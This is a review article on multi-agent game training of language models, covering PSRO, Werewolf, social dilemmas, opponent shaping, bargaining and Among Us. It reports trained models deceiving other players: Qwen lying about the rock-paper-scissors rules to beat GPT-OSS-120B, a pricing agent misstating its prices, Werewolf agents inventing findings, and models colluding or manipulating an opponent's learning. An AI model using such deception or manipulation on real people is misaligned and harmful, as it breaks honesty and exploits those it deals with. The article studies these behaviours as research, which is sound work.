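Responding only to the previous level produced the most exploitable strategies. In Colonel Blotto the strategies cycled, with each level beating the one before but sometimes losing to an older one, as happens in matching pennies when Even and Odd each reason one step further. Keeping older strategies mostly prevented this. When Kempinski and colleagues began deleting old moves from the PSRO set to save computing time, PSRO's exploitability quickly rose again.

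Plain prompting was hard to exploit in Colonel Blotto because the model spread its choices almost randomly over the 45 possible ways of dividing its troops. The mixture of all levels became less exploitable than plain prompting by the seventh round, and also won more. Kempinski and colleagues prove that a version of the PSRO method finds an equilibrium if the model has some chance of suggesting every move, since it will eventually try them all. Trying every move is practical when there are 45, but not when a move can be any sentence a player might say.

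### Reducing conversation to a few strategies

Werewolf players mostly act by talking. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with two werewolves and five villagers. The werewolves know each other and secretly eliminate a player each night. Each day, everyone discusses who the werewolves are and votes to remove someone. One villager, the Seer, can learn one player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect one player.

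CFR needs a fixed list of actions, so the method builds one from the model's own statements and revises it over several rounds of training. In each round, Llama-3-8B plays against itself and writes several different statements each time it has to speak. Another model turns each statement into a vector representing its meaning, and a clustering program groups similar vectors. Each group counts as one action, such as claiming to be the Seer or defending a teammate. CFR then learns how often to use each action, with neural networks estimating the regrets. Fine-tuning makes the language model more likely to produce statements from the groups that CFR favours, and the improved model generates new statements for the next round.

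(The description of this last step says that statements with lower regret are preferable. By the formula in the same work, high regret marks an action that would have earned more, so the wording is probably a slip.)

In the first round, one group of the werewolves' statements accidentally revealed their role. That group later disappeared, and the model learned to pose as the Seer and invent findings. Over three rounds of training, the agent's win rate against its final version rose from 54% to 73% as werewolves and from 18% to 27% as villagers. The best earlier agent won 69% as werewolves and 25% as villagers, but the uncertainty on these figures is around ten percentage points, so the new agent's lead could be chance. Xu, Gu and colleagues didn't train an opponent to look for weaknesses, so the agent's exploitability is unknown.

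A strategy that is safe against the listed actions can still fail against a statement that fits none of them. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) has the same problem, although its actions are instructions to the language model, such as a tone to take, and the model writes the message. PSRO can add new instructions to the list but can "never truly explore the infinite landscape of language".

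### Where equilibrium is the wrong target

Equilibrium play can give up a large profit against weak opponents. In Leduc Hold'em, ToolPoker beat two older learning programs, NFSP and DQN, by 11.5 and 18 chips over 100 games each. GPT-4.1-mini, with neither a solver nor poker fine-tuning, beat them by 41.5 and 60.5. But it lost 24 chips to the CFR solver, while ToolPoker lost 3. Luck matters a lot over 100 games, but these results fit the trade-off expected from Kuhn poker.

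Games that aren't zero-sum can have several equilibria, and strategies from different equilibria may not work together. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Either arrangement has a residual of zero, but a model that learned one will crash into a model that learned the other. The residual also doesn't distinguish good equilibria from bad ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect have a residual of zero, though they earn only a third as much per round as two who always cooperate.

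With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its user a minimum result. In Diplomacy, for example, two players can attack a third together. The convergence proof for DipLLM covers two-player zero-sum games. Xu, Chai and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the approach carries over to larger games, and their win rates support this, but only for the opponents they tested.

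### Equilibria over prompts

People who use language models as agents often choose the prompt and leave the action to the model. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) therefore treats the prompt as the player's strategy, which a model with fixed weights turns into probabilities over actions. A pair of prompts is an equilibrium if neither player could raise their expected payoff by changing only their own prompt. If the list of available prompts is finite and players may choose among them at random, at least one equilibrium exists, for the same reason as in Nash's theorem.

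The resulting play can differ from an ordinary equilibrium because there may be no prompt that makes the model act as the equilibrium requires. Suppose that in matching pennies, Even has two prompts, which produce heads 70% and 60% of the time, and Odd has two, which produce tails half the time and always. Even does best with the 60% prompt and Odd with constant tails. Neither can gain by switching prompts, yet Even loses an average of 0.2 a round, whereas ordinary equilibrium play would average zero. Even could avoid the loss with a prompt that produced heads half the time.

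## Games where both sides can gain: selfish play and opponent shaping

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has both selfish and cooperative equilibria. When Piche and colleagues rewarded each model for its own payoff in three social dilemmas, training led to the selfish outcome every time. They tested models with four to eight billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

### Three games that tempt players to be greedy

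The first game is ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt labels the moves A and B and never names the game, which makes it harder for a model to rely on training data about the game.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round. Each hat, book or ball is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and both players see all the values. They value at least one kind of item differently, but the whole collection is worth the same to both. Each player states how many of each item it wants, without seeing the other's request. If the requests for an item add up to more than ten, the players share it in proportion to their requests.

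Suppose two players are dividing ten hats, each worth 10 points to the first player and 1 to the second. If both ask for all ten, each gets five, so they score 50 and 5 points. If the second player asks for none, the first scores 100. Within a round, a player always gets more by asking for more, but over many rounds both do better by leaving each item to whoever values it more. Two greedy players average 82.5 points a round, and two perfect cooperators would average 127.5.

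In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins without knowing at first what the coins are worth to each of them. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, which may be a lie, and then both submit their requests for coins. Both players see the hands and requests before the next round, so a player can find out that the other lied and retaliate. Players who report their hands honestly and leave all the coins to the winner average 50 points a round, since each wins half the time. If both always ask for everything, they average 27.5.

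Piche and colleagues trained the models through self-play, using a multiplayer version of GRPO. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. The models trained on Trust-and-Split told each other their hands truthfully but still asked for all the coins.

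When neither model reciprocates reliably, training reinforces defection because it earns more in each round.

Models vary widely in how much they cooperate before this training. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The newest Google models cooperated throughout repeated games but always defected when the other player could no longer punish them. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also reports that models tend to cooperate over repeated rounds, including in a game between competing firms, where cooperation amounts to collusion.

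### Why rewarding the total doesn't solve the problem

One remedy is to reward each model for the sum of both players' payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, models that Piche and colleagues trained this way earned 49.9 points a round when they played each other, almost the maximum. Against models trained only for their own payoffs, they earned 17.5 and their opponents earned 50.6.

The cooperators had practised only with partners that shared their goal, so they had no reason to learn to retaliate. They protected themselves worse than a player who simply asks for all the coins with the winning hand and none with the losing hand, and would average 25 against a greedy opponent. The cooperators probably gave up coins even when they held the winning hand.

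*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) had found the same weakness in small neural networks playing a similar negotiation game. Networks trained on the sum of both players' rewards did well with each other, but kept cooperating with selfish opponents that exploited them.

### LOLA: allowing for the other player's next update

To cooperate without being easy to exploit, a player has to make its cooperation depend on how the other player behaves. Researchers have tried to produce this conditional cooperation through opponent shaping, in which a player chooses its actions partly for their effect on how the other player learns or responds. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such method, LOLA.

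An ordinary learner adjusts its own weights, $\theta_1$, to increase its expected payoff $V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, treating the other player's weights, $\theta_2$, as fixed. LOLA instead increases the payoff it expects after the other player's next update:

$$V^1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V^2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

Here $V^2$ is the other player's expected payoff and $\eta$ sets the size of its update. The update $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, because what the other player learns depends on how the first one plays. When LOLA updates the first player, it therefore takes into account how that player's strategy changes the direction of the other's learning.

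Suppose the second player defects once against a cooperator and then goes back to cooperating. With the payoffs above, it gains 2 by earning 5 instead of 3. If the first player ignores the defection, the second player keeps that gain and learns to defect. If the first player copies the defection in the next round, the second player earns 0 there instead of 3, so it loses more than it gained and learns to cooperate. LOLA takes into account how the first player's response changes what the second player learns, while an ordinary learner does not.

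Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Two ordinary learners ended with an average of −1.98, and two LOLA learners with −1.06. LOLA learners played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, and ordinary learners with 21%. When a LOLA learner met an ordinary one, it earned −1.28 and its opponent −1.54, so a selfish player would have reason to adopt LOLA against either type of opponent.

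LOLA also stopped the circling in matching pennies. Pairs of LOLA learners reached the 50-50 equilibrium with 99% probability, while ordinary learners never did. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA learner anticipates that exploiting an opponent's habit wins more now but creates a habit of its own that the opponent can exploit at the next update.

LOLA isn't practical for large language models, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of weights. It also requires access to the other player's weights. When Foerster and colleagues made the learners estimate these from past play in the Coin Game, cooperation weakened. In this game, taking any coin earns a player 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2 points. The share of coins taken that matched the taker's own colour fell from about 80% to about 60%.

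LOLA also assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each learner tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. *LOQA* (2024) avoids simulating the other player's update. Instead, it assumes that players are more likely to choose actions that are worth more to them, so one player can influence another by changing what the other's actions are worth.

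### Advantage Alignment: reciprocity from a changed advantage

Duque and colleagues built on this idea and reduced opponent shaping to one extra term in the advantage. For player 1 in round $t$, the modified advantage is

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

Here $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the ordinary advantages of players 1 and 2 in round $t$. The sum measures how well earlier rounds went for player 1. The discount $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term, and $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary advantage.

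The extra term changes how much player 2 gains from its earlier moves. If those moves helped player 1, treating player 2 well now makes them more profitable for player 2, so it will learn to repeat them. If they hurt player 1, treating player 2 badly makes them less profitable.

Suppose $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and player 1 is choosing its move in round 3. Cooperating has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and +2 for player 2, while defecting has advantages of +1 and −2, respectively. Ordinary training would reinforce defection whatever had happened in earlier rounds.

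If player 2 treated player 1 well in the first two rounds, each of those rounds might have an advantage of +1 for player 1. The sum is then $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$, and multiplying by $\beta\gamma$ gives 1.54. The modified advantage of cooperating is $-1 + 1.54 \times 2 = 2.08$, and that of defecting is −2.08, so training now reinforces cooperation.

If player 2 treated player 1 badly, the two earlier advantages might be −1 each, and the multiplier becomes −1.54. Cooperating now gets $-1 - 1.54 \times 2 = -4.08$, and defecting gets +4.08.

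| Player 1's move | Ordinary advantage | After two good rounds | After two bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | +2.08 | −4.08 |
| Defect | +1 | −2.08 | +4.08 |

The formula measures only how well player 1 did, not how player 2 behaved. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, player 1's payoff shows what player 2 did. Player 1 earns 5 or 3 if player 2 cooperates and 1 or 0 if player 2 defects, and the average of the four payoffs is 2.25. A round is therefore better than average exactly when player 2 cooperated, which is why the formula leads to something close to tit-for-tat.

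Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two players' advantages, so both methods rely on much the same mechanism. They also prove that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. This keeps a cooperative equilibrium stable, but it also prevents the term from moving two players out of mutual defection once they have fully settled there.

Advantage Alignment worked for small networks in Commons Harvest, a seven-player game where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking can destroy the supply. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the best alternative scored 0.94. Duque and colleagues selected the best of ten training runs for this test, so a typical run may do worse.

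### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen2.5-7B and kept a buffer of earlier versions of the model as opponents. In each training game, the model had a 50% chance of facing its current version and a 50% chance of facing an earlier one. Without the buffer, a model can learn to do well against its latest version while losing the ability to deal with older ones. Each saved version is a small set of added weights, so the buffer takes up little space.

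In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained model cooperated with itself and with a player that always cooperated. Against a player that always defected, it lost the first round and then defected too. The table gives average points per round for the other two games, with the two players' scores separated by a slash. The cooperative and greedy players are fixed programs in Split No-Comm and trained models in Trust-and-Split.

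| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy / greedy | 82.5 / 82.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment / itself | 109.8 / 109.8 | 41.6 / 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment / greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment / cooperative | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Cooperative / greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |

Against greedy players, the Advantage Alignment model did slightly worse than its opponent but earned almost as much as it would have by being greedy itself. Playing with a copy of itself, it earned 86% of the maximum in Split No-Comm. But it took more than its fair share from players that cooperated unconditionally, especially in Split No-Comm.

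These averages cover eight training runs, two of which turned greedy. If those two earned the greedy score of 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50, so the method tends to either work well or fail completely. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model used to generate text no longer matched those used to compute its updates. Its language then drifted and it stopped following the required format.

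When Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained Qwen model to play tit-for-tat and explained how, it did so in the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest of the three games, but it didn't cooperate as robustly in the other two.

To find out which parts of the training mattered, the researchers removed one part at a time and ran each version three times. The group baseline compares games with the same deal.

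| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of earlier opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was necessary in all three games. Without the buffer, the model played greedily in Split No-Comm but did just as well in Trust-and-Split. The group baseline mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation make results vary more from game to game.

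The strength of the extra term, $\beta$, also needs tuning. If $\beta$ is too small, the models learn to play greedily. If it is too large, a model can increase the extra term by making its own results worse, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that worked in each game, and these values ranged from 0.5 to 2.

Training failed with a different model family. All three runs of Olmo3 7B on Trust-and-Split, with the settings used for Qwen, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Retuning might have helped, but the positive results so far come only from Qwen2.5.

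Training also requires the other player's advantages, which are calculated from its rewards. Those rewards are available in self-play, but a company training against a competitor's agent would usually not have them. The finished model doesn't need this information when it plays.

### Exploiting a larger model

In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS-120B used low reasoning effort and its weights stayed fixed, while Qwen received ordinary rewards for its own payoff. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to earn more than its opponent, and its lead kept growing.

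Part of its success came from lying about the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, for example, it might insist that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and in one published example it did arithmetic in its reasoning without checking whether the claim was true. Training against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, led to the same kind of deception after about 150 steps, although Piche and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

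A new model trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment player learned to cooperate instead. The fixed player retaliated against greedy play, so the learner earned more by cooperating. This result held on average over eight runs.

The comparison favours the Advantage Alignment model in one respect, because it had trained extensively on Trust-and-Split and GPT-OSS-120B had not. Practice at the game, including against greedy opponents, might explain some of its resistance. Although one learner failed to exploit it, a stronger or longer-trained opponent might still be able to. The successful attacks on GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano are firmer evidence of a weakness, though only at low reasoning effort, and both models are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

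### ShapeLLM: learning across an opponent's updates

Advantage Alignment adds to each update a term for the other player's payoff. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, instead let a model learn how to influence an opponent by observing how that opponent learns. Their method, ShapeLLM, uses two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One is the shaper, and the other is an ordinary learner trained to maximise its own payoff.

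Training consists of trials, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updates its weights after every episode, based on that episode. The shaper updates its weights only at the end of the trial, based on its total reward across all five episodes. A move that loses the shaper points now can therefore be worthwhile if it teaches the opponent to play in a way that earns the shaper more points later.

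The shaper's prompt contains the result of the last round and a count of how often each combination of moves has occurred in the trial, such as "both cooperated: 12". The opponent's prompt contains the last round's result but not the counts. The shaper has no access to the opponent's weights.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested the method on three games in which the shaper could benefit at its opponent's expense. In their prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 4 instead of 5, while the other payoffs are still 3, 1 and 0. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 3. If both swerve, each earns 2, and if neither does, each loses 5.

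| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent ended up cooperating almost all the time with a shaper that almost always defected. The opponent could have guaranteed itself a payoff of at least 1 a round, ten times what it earned, by always defecting. The shaper had steered the opponent's learning to a bad result. Threats and promises can't explain this, because an opponent responding sensibly to them would never accept less than it could guarantee itself. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and finally reduced it further. An opponent that rarely defects has few chances to learn that defecting earns more,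 which may partly explain why this one kept cooperating.

The shaper's extra information didn't produce these results by itself. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a running count of outcomes within each episode, it still ended up in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and scored near zero in matching pennies. In Chicken, it outscored its opponent at first, 2.60 to 1.38. But when they changed the labels for the opponent's moves, which altered the opponent's initial habits, the learner scored 1 and the opponent 3. ShapeLLM beat opponents with a range of starting habits in all three games.

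The same method can benefit both players when the shaper's incentives favour it. In a stag hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. A player who hunts stag alone gets nothing, while the other gets 3 for a hare. Ordinary learners settled on hare in nine of ten runs and averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both players hunted stag and averaged 3.96.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma by raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The opponent's payoffs stayed the same, so it still had a reason to defect in each round, but the pair learned to cooperate, with payoffs of 5.88 for the shaper and 2.86 for the opponent. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs would have been less useful. That sum is higher when the shaper cooperates, whatever the opponent does, so in equilibrium the shaper would cooperate and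 the opponent would defect.

These experiments use one small model, games with two possible moves, and single-token answers, so neither player can explain its moves or negotiate. They show that a language model can exploit another's learning process, but not how easily this would happen between larger models that reason and talk. The attack also depends on the opponent continuing to train on its interactions with the shaper, so it doesn't work on a deployed model whose weights are fixed. Qwen's success against GPT-OSS-120B shows, however, that a fixed model can be exploited in other ways.

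### Cooperation by inferring the other player's strategy

A model can also adapt during a game through in-context learning, which means responding to the record of play without changing its weights. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that this can lead selfish learners to cooperate without a LOLA-style update or a separate shaper. Their learners were small recurrent neural networks that process a game one round at a time, not language models.

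Each learner played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, half against another learner and half against a simple program. The program had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The learner wasn't told which kind of opponent it had and could find out only from the opponent's moves.

Weis and colleagues trained the learners in two ways, both of which led them to cooperate with each other. One was a standard policy-gradient method. The other trained a network to predict the rest of the game, used it to simulate the next 15 rounds, and favoured the moves with better simulated results.

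To explain why, they reproduced the process in stages:

1. They trained a learner only against the random programs. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to a best response.
2. They froze that learner and trained a new one against it. The new learner discovered extortion, which means cooperating just enough to make the other player keep cooperating, while taking a larger share of the payoff.
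3. They trained two extortionists against each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more within a game, and later weight updates reinforced the change.

Being able to adapt therefore makes a learner open to extortion, but when both players can adapt and extort, each puts pressure on the other. The last stage was less reliable with the standard policy-gradient method. Its learners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

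Cooperation also gave way to mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the random programs, or when they told each learner at the start who its opponent was. A learner told that it faces another learner doesn't need to work out how its opponent responds, so it has less reason to develop the adaptability that extortion exploits.

Varied opponents thus prevented greedy play, which the buffer of earlier opponents could not do alone. When Piche and colleagues kept the buffer but removed the Advantage Alignment term, every run became greedy. Their buffer held only earlier versions of the same model, which were becoming greedier, whereas many of the random programs rewarded cooperation or punished defection.

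Weis and colleagues expect their approach to extend to language models, which already learn in context. But existing models often cooperate less when they can see more of the game. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B played the prisoner's dilemma without written reasoning. It cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in both conditions.

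Ordinary assistant training seems to strengthen this effect. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models from seven families before and after such training. Averaged over six games, a longer visible history reduced cooperation in every assistant-trained model, and in six of the seven families the drop was larger than in the original model. None of this training used the mixed opponents that Weis and colleagues rely on, so the results don't rule out their method for language models. But they suggest that giving a model more history to learn from, without changing how it trains, could make cooperation less likely.

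## Games played through conversation: bargaining and hidden roles

The record of past moves in a repeated game is accurate, but when players can also talk, what they say may be false. A message has no direct effect on payoffs and changes the result only by influencing what the listener believes and does. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a perfectly rational listener would ignore the other player's messages, because the speaker can gain from being believed only at the listener's expense. Talking before a round of rock-paper-scissors therefore helps only against an opponent who responds to it poorly. In bargaining, the players' interests partly overlap, so a listener has reason to believe some of what it hears. That trust makes honest messages useful but also lets a speaker gain by lying.

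### A bargain with private values

*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) tests negotiation with games including Deal or No Deal. In one of the paper's examples, players A and B divide a book, two hats and two balls. The book is worth nothing to A and 6 points to B. Each hat is worth 1 point to either player. Each ball is worth 4 points to A and 1 to B. Neither player can see the other's values. They exchange messages, and then each submits a list of the items it wants. If the lists conflict, both players score zero.

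If A and B agree on an even split without discussing their values, each takes a hat and a ball, and they toss a coin for the book. Each player then gets an average of 5 points. If both instead say honestly what they want, A can take both balls and a hat for 9 points, and B can take the book and a hat for 7.

A can do better by bluffing. It tells B that it values the book at 6 points and every other item at 1, then offers to give up the book in return for all the hats and balls. If B believes this, it expects A to keep the book if B refuses, which would leave B with at most 4 points. B accepts and gets 6 points, and A gets 10. The bluff would backfire if B instead offered A the book and kept everything else, because that deal is worth nothing to A.

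By its own account, A is offering to give up an item worth 6 points for items worth 4, so B can also infer that the account is probably false and A wants something else in the pile. B can then insist on the book and both hats. A still gets 8 points from the balls, which is better than no deal, and B also gets 8.

| How they reach the deal | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split without information | 5 | 5 | 10 |
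| Both tell the truth | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| B believes A's bluff | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| B sees through the bluff | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Honest information raises the total from 10 to 16. The bluff and the inference only move points from one player to the other.

### Whether reasoning improves deals

Hakimov and colleagues compared models playing conversational games with extended reasoning on and off. In two of the games, players rearrange objects on separate grids until the grids match, or agree on which items to keep aboard a sinking balloon. The same model played both sides, in English, German and Italian. The score, out of 100, is the share of games the model completed within the rules multiplied by the quality of the results.

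| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-80B | 19.0 | 75.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 10.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.7 | 15.1 |

Reasoning made GPT-5 almost four times as expensive to run, and GPT-5-mini got nearly the same score for less money. Llama's decline may have little to do with reasoning itself, because its "on" version is a separate model that another company fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. More reasoning wasn't always productive. Qwen3 repeated the same thought or action at least three times in 60% of the reasoning samples that Hakimov and colleagues checked.

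These scores don't show that reasoning helps a model gain an advantage over an opponent. When players aimed to maximise their own points in Deal or No Deal, deals were scored on whether one player could have gained without the other losing. All three 16-point deals above would get full marks, including the one that A won by bluffing. Some of the improvement may also come from following the rules better, since a single formatting mistake in Deal or No Deal ends the game.

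Prompting a model to think about its opponent can also help a weak negotiator. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), such prompting substantially improved a simple bargaining agent. It helped an agent that already learned from bargaining feedback only slightly, raising its score from 1.760 to 1.792.

### GameTalk: tracing a result back to one message

If the only payoff comes at the end of a conversation, the training method has to determine which messages contributed to it. *GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) compared three ways of doing this by training a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters against a fixed copy of the original model. On each turn the model reasons privately, then sends a message, makes a move or does both, depending on the game.

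Two of the methods branch the conversation. At one of the learner's turns, the program makes eight copies of the conversation so far. The learner writes a new response in each copy, and each conversation then continues independently to the end. Training changes only the probability of the responses at the branching point. Because the copies have the same history, any difference in their final payoffs comes from the new responses or from chance later in the conversation.

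The first branching method is GRPO, which compares each payoff with the group's average. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares responses in pairs. For a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$ to the same conversation $x$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

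where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy of the model, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

Suppose four branches of rock-paper-scissors end in two wins, a draw and a loss, worth 2, 2, 1 and 0. GRPO gives the four responses advantages of +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. DPO trains on five of the six possible pairs and skips the pair of wins because their scores are tied.

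The third method, STaR (self-taught reasoner), has the model play complete conversations without branching, keeps those with the highest payoffs and trains the model to imitate everything it wrote in them. A foolish message in a winning conversation is therefore reinforced as much as a clever one.

#### Rewarding prediction and rewarding influence

Conchello Vendrell and colleagues also measured three things during the conversation by asking both models for the probabilities of their next moves:

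- how closely the learner's prediction of its opponent matches the opponent's own probabilities
- how good the learner's move would be if its prediction were right
- how much the learner could earn with a best response to the opponent's actual probabilities

Leverage opportunity is the highest average score a player can get, given how likely the opponent is to choose each move. Suppose a game of rock, paper, scissors gives 2 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Against an opponent that chooses all three moves equally often, the leverage opportunity is 1. If the conversation leads the opponent to play rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, it rises to 1.25, which is what paper scores on average. If the opponent is certain to play rock, it is 2.

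They first tested these measures as extra rewards in GRPO training on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the learner can't play paper and its opponent doesn't know this.

| Training reward | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 17% | 49% |
| Game payoff | 42% | 31% |
| Payoff and accurate prediction | 21% | 43% |
| Payoff and leverage | 56% | 16% |
| Payoff, leverage and natural language | 57% | 17% |

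Rewarding accurate prediction improved the model's predictions but made it play much worse. Rewarding leverage improved play but made predictions worse, and the model in the last row predicted its opponent less accurately than the untrained model did. The bonus for natural language was needed because the leverage reward alone produced curt messages such as "rock".

#### Results in three games

The main experiment used the combination in the last row. In the pricing game, two firms talk and set prices over five rounds, and the firm with the lower price makes all the sales. A firm scores 1 if it earns all the profit a monopolist could, so two firms that cooperate perfectly score 0.5 each. In the bargaining game, the learner buys goods from a wholesaler, and a score of 0.5 means the two split the gains evenly.

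| Method | Rock-paper-scissors wins | Pricing | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31% | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| GRPO | 73% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 71% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| STaR | 51% | −0.05 | 0.34 |

DPO did best in the two more complex games, and GRPO was slightly ahead in rock-paper-scissors. STaR was little better than no training in pricing and slightly worse than no training in bargaining.

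The DPO-trained model deceived its opponent to reach a pricing score of 0.44, close to the score for perfect cooperation. In a published example, it sent a message calling $135 a fair price and then charged $123. Later it described $145 as reasonable and charged $124. It undercut the other firm in all five rounds, so the other firm earned nothing. The model made about $215,000, compared with $165,000 if both firms had charged the best joint price throughout.

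A competent opponent would have stopped believing it after a round or two, but this opponent was an untrained model with three billion weights. It also bargained badly. In another example, it first offered boots that cost it $40 a pair for $30, then accepted $8.33 a pair for 15 pairs, losing $475. The results show that training through conversation can teach a model to exploit a particular weak opponent, but there were no tests against other opponents.

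### Hidden roles: rewarding listeners and speakers

In hidden-role games, a few players secretly work against the rest, and the group tries to identify them by talking. Xu, Gu and colleagues grouped the possible statements in one such game, Werewolf, into a few strategies. Another approach is to reward each message for its effect on the players who hear it.

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies the second approach to a text version of Among Us. Four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss it and vote to eject a player. The model, RWKV, has 1.5 billion weights.

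After every message, the program asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probability it gives to the real imposter, $q$. Those probabilities supply two training signals:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau), \qquad r_{\text{speak}} = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}$$

Here $\tau$ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard, and $B$ is the sum of the crewmates' probabilities for $q$. The first signal trains each listener to identify the imposter. The second rewards the speaker for moving the group towards the right answer. If three surviving crewmates give the imposter probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 before a message and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 after it, the speaker earns 0.7. The imposter trains with the sign of the speaking reward reversed, so it is rewarded for lowering the crewmates' probabilities for $q$.

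Untrained models, even one with seven billion weights, won fewer than 20% of games as crewmates. Models trained with the full method won twice as often as those trained on game results alone. Most of that improvement came from the listening signal, and the speaking reward added relatively little. When Sarkar and colleagues trained crewmates and imposters against each other in turn, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

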